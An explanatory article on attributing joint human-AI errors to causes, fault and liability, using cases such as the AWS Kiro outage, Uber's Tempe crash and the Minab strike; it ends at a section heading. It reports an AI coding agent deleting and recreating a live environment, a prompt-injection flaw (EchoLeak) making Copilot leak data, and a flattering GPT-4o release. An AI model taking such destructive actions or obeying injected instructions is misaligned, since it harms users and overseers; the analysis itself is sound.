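# Attributing a joint human-AI error to one contributor after the fact

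## What it means to blame one party for a joint error

A joint human-AI error is a bad outcome to which both a person's act or omission and an AI system's output or action contributed. For example, a doctor accepts a wrong reading from diagnostic software, or an engineer lets a coding agent act unchecked on a live system. Afterwards, investigators, employers and courts want to know which contributor caused the outcome. There are usually more than two candidates, because the company that built the AI system and the organisation that deployed it also made choices that affected the outcome.

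A public dispute of this kind arose in February 2026 over an interruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected, which made this "a user access control issue,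 not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson added that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

The two accounts can both be true. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. If it happened, the service would presumably have stayed up if the agent had chosen a less drastic repair, and the deletion would have failed if the role had had narrower permissions. The Financial Times described one of these causes and Amazon described the other. But the phrase "not AI" does not follow from Amazon's account. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That may be true, but an engineer who deletes an environment by hand is also a cause of its deletion.

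It is also unclear who the "user" was. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the engineer had set those permissions or inherited them. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which the company would normally require. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which The Decoder thought fit poorly with the "user error" explanation. The new rule is consistent with either account, though, because a second reviewer can stop a reckless deletion whether a person or an agent proposes it. But it does point to the organisation as another contributor, since it had let a single engineer's approval be enough.

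An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* instead attributed the interruption to a malfunction of the AI system. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The number of incidents was also disputed. Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

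### Causal contribution, fault and liability

Blaming one party for a joint error is difficult partly because the verb "attribute" covers three separate questions. Causal contribution is how much a party's conduct helped cause the outcome, whether or not the conduct was wrong. Fault is a party's failure to meet a standard of conduct that applied to it. Legal liability is whether the law makes the party pay or punishes it.

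Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, draw a similar division from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, with a separate category for the tasks and duties that come with a role. For causal responsibility, a party need only be a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the most important one. Conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. On the reported facts, Kiro's command, the broad role and the missing second reviewer form such a set, so each counts as a cause.

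The answers to the three questions can differ for the same party. An engineer who followed every rule may still have contributed to an outage by pressing the button that started it, without being at fault. A radiologist who never looks at a scan is at fault even if looking would have changed nothing because the tumour was invisible on it. Liability can arise without fault, as when a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product. It can even fall on a party that contributed nothing. *What's my role?* (2024), which concerns safety-critical AI systems, makes this point about vicarious liability, under which an employer typically pays for an employee's wrong. The employee's conduct must still have caused the harm.

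Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. "The AI caused it" may therefore be a good answer to the causal question, but on this view an inquiry into fault or liability must also examine the people and institutions that built, deployed and used the system.

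Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators, who study accidents to prevent future ones, to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, provided everyone remembers that causation is only one of the conditions for blame.

Anglo-American law conventionally splits causation into cause in fact and proximate cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Under the usual test for cause in fact, the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Proximate cause concerns whether the link between act and harm is close enough for liability, and theorists disagree about whether that is a question of fact or of policy. When several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, the law commonly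 holds each of them liable, however a court then divides the damages. So proof that one party was a but-for cause does not by itself clear another.

### One case and the average of many

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that claim about rates is right, it does not establish whether an agent's choice brought down a particular service in December.

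Statisticians distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the difference with Ann, who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large randomised trial (the figures are invented), 30% of people who took aspirin recovered, against 12% of those who did not. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, these figures are all she needs to decide. But if she takes the aspirin and her headache goes away, she cannot be sure the aspirin cured it. She might have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill. On these figures, the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range.

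When an outcome has two possible contributors, there is more that we may not know about its cause. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer. Perhaps the cancer needed both exposures, either alone would have been enough, only one of them mattered, or it would have developed regardless. Records of how often smokers and asbestos workers fall ill cannot show which of these is true of this worker, so Luo and colleagues average over the possibilities. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) defines causes separately at the individual level because a factor such as diet may cause high blood pressure in a population without causing it in a given patient.

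The same holds for AI. A tool that halves the number of cancers a hospital misses may still be a cause of a particular miss, and a tool with a very poor record may have played no part in it. Average performance is the right evidence for deciding whether to keep the tool. It is only a starting point for explaining a particular miss, and an investigator has to add whatever the records of that case show.

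### Who was doing what

The comparisons possible in a single case depend on how the person and the AI system divided the work. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes how researchers have graded such divisions since Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For attribution, three broader categories are enough.

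In the simplest case, the AI advises and the human decides. In March 2026, for example, Amazon disputed reports about outages on its retail site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again spoke of user error and called the cause "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept under the but-for test, since an engineer with accurate advice would probably not have made that mistake. It makes more sense as an explanation of why the mistake spread as far as it did, which Amazon attributed to its own systems. According to press accounts relayed by Fortune (2026), an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss it. When an AI only advises,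 its output leads to harm through the human's decision, so the investigator has to work out what the person would have done with better advice or with none.

A human may instead supervise automation that acts unless someone steps in. The human's contribution to an error is then typically a failure to act. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Porter and colleagues recount that the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable, although the engineering failures were well documented. They cite two terms, "liability sink" and "moral crumple zone", for this pattern in which the nearest human takes the blame for a whole system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which participants similarly held a person more responsible for a mistake when the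 teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Before blaming a supervisor for failing to intervene, one has to know whether an attentive person would have had enough time and warning to do so.

Some AI systems pass only their uncertain cases to a human reviewer, so no one reviews their confident mistakes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) assigns responsibility for those mistakes to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism. It does so even when the reviewer would have made the same mistake, while accepting that a flag would then have had no causal effect on the outcome. Although the paper presents its method as causal, this rule judges the system by what it ought to have done, which is closer to fault than to causal contribution.

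The Kiro interruption is a case of an agent acting with permissions that a human granted. In such cases, the person contributes mainly at the start, by granting access and deciding which actions need approval, and may never see the command that does the damage. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. If they are right, someone chose the agent's level of autonomy, and that choice could be a cause of the error.

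Users are also approving individual steps less often. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom, according to The Decoder's report on a study by the company. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an "auto mode" would become the default on several of its plans, and in October that the default would extend to most Claude apps. In this mode an automated check reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. In the company's testing, it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). When a risky action gets through, the approver may have been a second piece of software, running on a default that the developer chose.

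### Counterfactuals, baselines and a missed cancer

Whatever the arrangement, the causal question depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this case had one thing been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory is the best known of its kind, held the past fixed up to the moment of the change. To ask what would have happened had an engineer refused a command, one therefore changes only the engineer's response and keeps the agent's proposal as it was, rather than imagining a more sensible agent whose proposal needed no refusal.

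We can't say what would have happened if someone had acted differently until we specify the alternative. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ann, who took two aspirins. If she had not, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. They call the specified alternative the "counterfactual foil"; a plainer word is baseline. Qi and colleagues call it a reference action, and count an action as blameworthy to the extent that it makes the bad outcome more probable than the reference action would.

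Choosing the baseline takes judgement, which brings ideas about proper conduct into a seemingly factual inquiry. TechTarget reported that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software, only 48% said they always check AI-generated code before committing it. A developer's failure to check may therefore explain little when the baseline is what developers commonly do, but may be decisive when the baseline is what a careful reviewer would do.

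A structural causal model expresses such comparisons as a set of equations, each stating how one variable depends on others. The approach goes back to the statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, and Halpern and Pearl used it in *Causes and Explanations* to define what counts as an actual cause. For the reported Kiro case, one equation could state that the environment disappears if the agent issues the delete command, the role permits it and no reviewer stops it. A second could state that the service fails if the environment disappears. To answer a counterfactual question, an investigator keeps the background facts of the case, sets one variable to a new value (for example, the role does not permit deletion) and works through the remaining equations. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to know whether the equations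 are right. For example, an agent that meets a refusal might look for another way to delete the environment, and whoever writes the model has to decide whether to allow for that.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system marks a scan as clear although it shows a cancer. The radiologist accepts the result without checking the scan, and the cancer is missed. The AI's baseline is a correct result, which would mark the scan as suspicious. The radiologist's baseline is a competent reader who examines the scan before signing. Suppose the probability of a missed cancer depends on the AI and the radiologist as follows.

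| AI's result | Radiologist's conduct | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts unchecked | 1 |
| Wrong | Checks competently | 0.3 |
| Correct | Accepts unchecked | 0.1 |
| Correct | Checks competently | 0 |

The 0.3 reflects a cancer faint enough that a competent reader sometimes agrees when told the scan is clear. The 0.1 reflects the chance that a correct warning fails because nobody looked closely at what it pointed to. The top row shows what happened. The other rows are comparisons for testing whether different conduct would have prevented the miss and for dividing responsibility between the radiologist and the system. A real inquiry would also have to include the developer who trained the system and the hospital that decided how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, both of which the table leaves out.

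## Investigating the incident: records, timeline and contributing factors

The missed-cancer example started from two assumptions, that the AI system gave a wrong result and that the radiologist accepted it unchecked. In a real case, an investigator has to establish whether each is true. The radiologist may remember examining the scan. The hospital's software may have logged how long the images stayed open, or only the signature at the end. Counterfactual tests and shares of responsibility both depend on such facts, so a mistake about them makes the conclusions unreliable.

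### Building the timeline

An investigator first needs a timeline that puts the AI system's outputs and the person's actions on the same clock. For most joint errors, building this timeline requires the following records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI displayed, and when | What the person could have known before acting | Deploying organisation |
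| The person's judgement before seeing the AI's output | Whether the output changed the person's mind | Deploying organisation, if anyone |
| Model version and settings | Whether anyone can run the same system again | Developer |
| Prompts, and any documents or web pages the model read | Whether the request was unclear or the information false | Developer or deploying organisation |
| Tool calls (an agent's commands to other software) and their results | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported doing | Developer or deploying organisation |
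| Permissions and approvals | Which actions the organisation and the user had allowed | Deploying organisation |

The person's first judgement is the most likely of these records to be missing, because it is recorded only if the workflow requires it. If a radiologist has to enter a reading before the software reveals its result, an investigator can see whether the result changed the reading. If the software shows its result first, the investigator has to rely mainly on what the radiologist remembers after everyone has learned that there was a cancer.

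For the AI's side, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches possible causes to the records that could confirm them. "System factors" come from the agent's development: its training data and methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). "Contextual factors" belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page with false content. "Cognitive errors", a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are visible flaws in the agent's conduct, which the paper classifies by stage: observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook an existing component, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose a risky way to collect card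 numbers, or choose a good way but leave out the error handling.

Some records bear on only one kind of cause. A change log can reveal a system factor, and the user's prompt can reveal a contextual one. The model's written reasoning and its actions bear on all three kinds of cause, so they are especially valuable. But as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

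EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of how public evidence can be incomplete. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information is enough to establish that the scaffolding failed to filter the email and that an attacker had put text where Copilot would read it, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two errors may need different repairs, and only internal logs could help tell them apart.

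The framework is less useful for the human half of a joint error. It treats the user mainly as a source of context, through unclear prompts and generous permissions, and its list of records omits what the user believed or would have done alone. An investigator who used only this framework would break the AI's contribution into many factors but leave the user's as one. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, can fill this gap. Its four levels are unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. For the radiologist, these might be signing without looking, tiredness, an overfull list of scans and the hospital's targets.

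Records may also be deleted before an investigation begins. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it for riskier uses or when an investigation begins. Thirty days may be plenty for an outage, which engineers notice within minutes, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more, and by then the investigator depends on whatever the hospital chose to keep.

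### When nobody can repeat the output

An accident investigator can often test the actual part that failed. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to run it again, which requires the same model version, settings, scaffolding and tools. A rerun tests a different system if the developer has since updated the model, and outsiders cannot run a retired model at all. The transcript still shows what the model did, but investigators can no longer use resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point with one thing changed, to check, for example, whether a clearer prompt would have led to a different action.

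Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave one open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order of some of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding can change which word the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The team made the answers identical by rewriting the low-level code, but an investigator can't apply that fix to a run that has already happened.

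Reruns show how often an error occurs under given conditions. If an agent deletes an environment in 5 of 100 reruns, the investigator learns that it is prone to do so in those conditions, and may also learn that a narrower prompt brings the number down to zero. This is useful evidence about the cause, but it does not identify what triggered the deletion in the original incident.

Updates can themselves cause incidents in ways that are hard to trace. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused this behaviour. Even with every record and full access to the model, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis.

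A developer who hurries to repair a system after an incident may destroy evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the EU's AI Act requires a provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### What EU law requires companies to log

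Under the general logging duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

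Neither duty applies yet. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys diagnostic software before August 2028 could therefore use it for years without the Act requiring any logs.

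It is less clear when the duty to report serious incidents will take effect. One online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on the later dates, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

When the logging rules do apply, they will only partly help with attribution. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from these records who checked a match, but a log could meet this standard without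 showing how long the person looked or what they thought before the system gave an answer.

The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies to retain data it considers necessary. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. An order cannot recover data that was deleted before the company received it.

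### Prevention, probable cause and the death in Tempe

The 2026 paper *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", so investigators borrow from older fields, above all aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings. It also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, partly so that people will speak freely.

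Annex 13 defines a contributing factor as an act, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less probable or less severe. This is weaker than the but-for test. In the missed-cancer table, a competent check would have cut the probability of a miss from 1 to 0.3, so the lack of a check was a contributing factor, even though nobody can say that a check would have caught this patient's cancer.

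The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, also declines to assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Yet Congress requires the Board to determine the "probable cause" of an accident. The Board writes a short statement that gives one or more failures as the probable cause and lists others as contributing. The but-for test can't justify this ranking, because every necessary condition passes it.

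A car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

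The Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but that prolonged distraction kept this operator from seeing Herzberg in time. It ruled out fatigue, substance impairment and inexperience.

The software failed by misclassifying Herzberg and wrongly predicting her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the software had changed its classification of her several times. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking could handle. Its design also ruled out emergency braking merely to reduce the force of a crash and relied on the operator to do that.

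Most of the findings concern Uber. Its Advanced Technologies Group had not adequately managed the risks of its system's known limits. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a usually reliable machine to stop watching it. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and it had no standalone safety division. The Board also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

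Little can be attributed to the software separately from the company. Engineers decided that the car should not brake when a collision could no longer be avoided, and managers decided to test it on public roads with that design. The NTSB treated even the wrong classification as the kind of failure to expect from a system under development, and one the company should have prepared for.

Nevertheless, the statement of probable cause first names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency as contributing factors that resulted from an inadequate safety culture. Someone who reads only the first sentence would conclude that a distracted operator caused the crash. They would miss the findings that Uber had relied on one person's attention as the system's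 last safeguard and had not protected that attention.

### Leveson's alternative to ranking causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the search for a principal cause. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a problem of control. "Controllers", which can be people, programs or institutions, are supposed to enforce constraints on the system, such as keeping a safe distance from pedestrians. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, which is possible even if every component works as designed.

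CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method that Leveson built on this model and explained in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). Its five steps might go as follows for Tempe.

1. The analyst assembles the basic facts: the boundaries of the system, the hazard, the constraint that failed, and the events, described without blame. Each event prompts questions. If the operator looked at her phone, the analyst asks why that seemed safe to her and whether anyone at Uber could have known.
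2. The analyst draws the control structure, including the feedback each controller receives. The driving system controlled the car, the operator supervised the driving system, Uber supervised the operator, and Arizona supervised Uber. The camera that faced the operator could have given Uber feedback about her attention.
3. The analyst examines each controller's responsibilities, actions and information, and its "process model", meaning its picture of whatever it controls. The operator was on her second loop of an established test route and may have pictured a car that could cope. The program's picture was an object whose type kept changing. Uber seems to have pictured an operator who watched the road.
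4. The analyst looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that eroded safety over time. Uber reduced the number of people in the car while its design still depended on a person for emergency braking.
5. The analyst recommends changes to the structure and a way to check that someone makes them.

Step three is especially useful for joint errors because analysts ask the same questions about the person and the program. Analysts who start with a category called "human error" tend to stop investigating once they have assigned a cause to it. Leveson wants them to explain why the action made sense to the person at the time, and the explanation usually involves a display, a schedule or a rule that someone else chose.

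An analyst using CAST must decide how far the control structure extends, such as whether it includes Arizona or Congress, and two analysts may draw it differently. CAST also does not weight the contributors, so an insurer cannot learn from a CAST report whether Uber contributed more than its operator.

### Do diffuse findings let the guilty escape?

Safety investigators have several reasons to resist naming one culprit. Any chain of causes extends beyond where an investigator stops, so the "root cause" partly depends on how long the investigator kept looking. Witnesses who fear punishment hide what they know. If a company dismisses a distracted operator but changes nothing else, the next operator faces the same long, dull drive.

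One objection is that a finding against everyone holds no one responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Calling the cause "systemic" may let a negligent manager escape blame. A safety board also can't compel anyone to act. In 2017 the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated systems after a crash. In March 2026 it closed that recommendation as "unacceptable action" and replaced it with a new one.

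That is a serious objection to treating a safety report as the final word, but a weaker one to the investigation itself, because Annex 13 only separates prevention from blame and leaves courts free to pursue blame. In Tempe, the Board described Uber's failures in detail, yet only the operator was convicted of a crime, so if Uber escaped, vague findings were not the reason. Because of the separation, however, the body with the best evidence may not say who was at fault, and the law keeps its report out of civil trials.

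### Two crashes in hands-free mode

The Board has since investigated two fatal crashes involving Fords using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that steers the car and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. The NTSB's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (31 March 2026), covers both. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford hit a stationary car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of both struck cars died. According to the data, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact.

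The statements of probable cause resemble the one for Tempe. In San Antonio, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the system's inability to detect the stationary car was a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was distracted and impaired by alcohol, with cannabis possibly worsening the impairment. Her speeding and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit were contributing factors. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, Newsday reported.

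All six new recommendations, by contrast, went to Ford and federal regulators. Ford's camera-based monitor checked for distraction, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. It also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in the same line of sight. The Board put the drivers first when it explained the crashes, but it put Ford and the regulators first when it considered how to prevent more. The word "cause" covers both explanation and prevention, although they are different purposes.

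The report also shows how missing records limit attribution. The Board learned of the San Antonio crash 19 days after it happened and of the Philadelphia crash after 30 days. One set of data transmitted by the San Antonio car ended about five and a half minutes before impact. No device recorded whether either driver had switched on a feature that adjusts the car's cruising speed to the posted limit, so the investigators had to infer it. The feature allows at most 20 mph above the limit, and the Philadelphia car was doing 71 or 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the feature must have been off. The San Antonio car was only about 5 mph over the limit, which was possible with the feature on or off, so the investigators could not determine the setting. The NTSB now wants new cars with driving automation to record when the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave, and any faults.

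### The nearest human

The term "moral crumple zone", which Porter and colleagues cite in connection with Tempe, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares it to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of an operator who had limited power to prevent the failure.

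One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reduced the flow of cooling water because they misread the state of the reactor, and early accounts stressed their error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Elish argues that the pilots had to take over suddenly in a hard situation, and that automation had given them little practice in flying by hand.

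Her claim is about how people distribute blame, and two historical cases cannot establish how often they do it in the way she describes. Nor does it mean that every blamed operator is innocent. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, and a better monitor would not have excused that. Investigators can apply her idea by comparing the blame a person receives with the control that person had. The Tempe operator had real control, since she could have looked up. But vigilance tends to fade when a machine rarely needs intervention, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. The operator's inattention was a failure, but it was also a foreseeable result of how Uber had designed the job.

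### Minab: rival attributions without a published finding

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system.

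Explanations spread well before any official finding. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Bloomberg later cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as factors. In September, a partisan newsletter repeated the list under a headline that mentioned only AI, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed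 a human had made the final decision.

An investigation into the Iran school strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

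Apart from the claim that Iran was responsible, these accounts are largely compatible. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. A human may then have relied on old images to approve the recommendation, after staffing cuts had removed people who might have caught the mistake. If Petraeus's statement is correct, a person approved the strike, but his statement doesn't establish whether that person had the time or any reason to doubt it.

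Palantir's statement could also be true. If a military database wrongly listed the building as a target, software that processed the entry as intended would still have recommended it. The recommendation would then be a cause of the deaths even though the software had not malfunctioned. "Overreliance on AI" describes what people and organisations did with the system's output, so it cannot support a headline that blames the AI alone. Such a headline could even reverse Elish's pattern by shifting blame to the machine from whoever cut the staff or left the images out of date.

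To choose between these possibilities, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed about the site, how old the images were and whether Maven showed their date, and who reviewed the recommendation and for how long. The AI Act would not have required anyone to keep such records, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Even a developer may not have them. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

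## Testing whether a different act would have prevented the error

Once investigators have established what each contributor did, they can apply the but-for test by asking whether the outcome would still have occurred if one contributor had acted differently. With a structural causal model, they can calculate the answer in three steps, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls abduction, action and prediction.

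1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background conditions, such as how faint a tumour was.
2. Action: change one act to its baseline and leave the background conditions alone.
3. Prediction: work through the equations again to find the new outcome.

In the missed-cancer example, the AI system wrongly marked a scan as clear and the radiologist accepted the result unchecked. There was a 0.3 probability that the cancer was faint enough to escape a competent check, and a 0.1 probability that a correct warning would have failed. The miss doesn't change either probability, because accepting a wrong result unchecked leads to a miss regardless of these background conditions. If the radiologist had checked competently and still missed the cancer, the investigator could infer that it was faint and raise the 0.3 to 1.

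Correcting the AI's result while the radiologist still signs without checking lowers the probability of a miss from 1 to 0.1, a drop of 0.9. Correcting the radiologist's conduct while the AI's result stays wrong lowers it from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Each error was therefore probably necessary for the miss. The two drops add up to 1.6, so they cannot be shares of a whole. In at least 60% of cases like this one, either correction alone would have prevented the miss, so these cases count towards both drops. Any rule for sharing responsibility has to divide this overlap.

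The 0.1 assumes that the radiologist would have signed a suspicious result as carelessly as a clear one. But a warning might have made the radiologist look, and then correcting the AI would almost certainly have prevented the miss. To allow for this, the model needs an equation for how the radiologist reacts to the AI's output.

This test changes only the act, so "had the radiologist checked" means the radiologist checking on the same afternoon, with the same excessive workload. To test the hospital's contribution, an investigator has to change something else, such as the number of scans per hour.

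*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if some action available to them would have guaranteed prevention, whatever everyone else did. In its example of a road collision, a car driver could have guaranteed safety by continuing through a yellow light, but the lorry driver had no such option. By this standard nobody is responsible for the missed cancer, because even a competent check or a correct warning can fail. That seems too strict for medicine, where few actions guarantee an outcome.

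### When either error was enough

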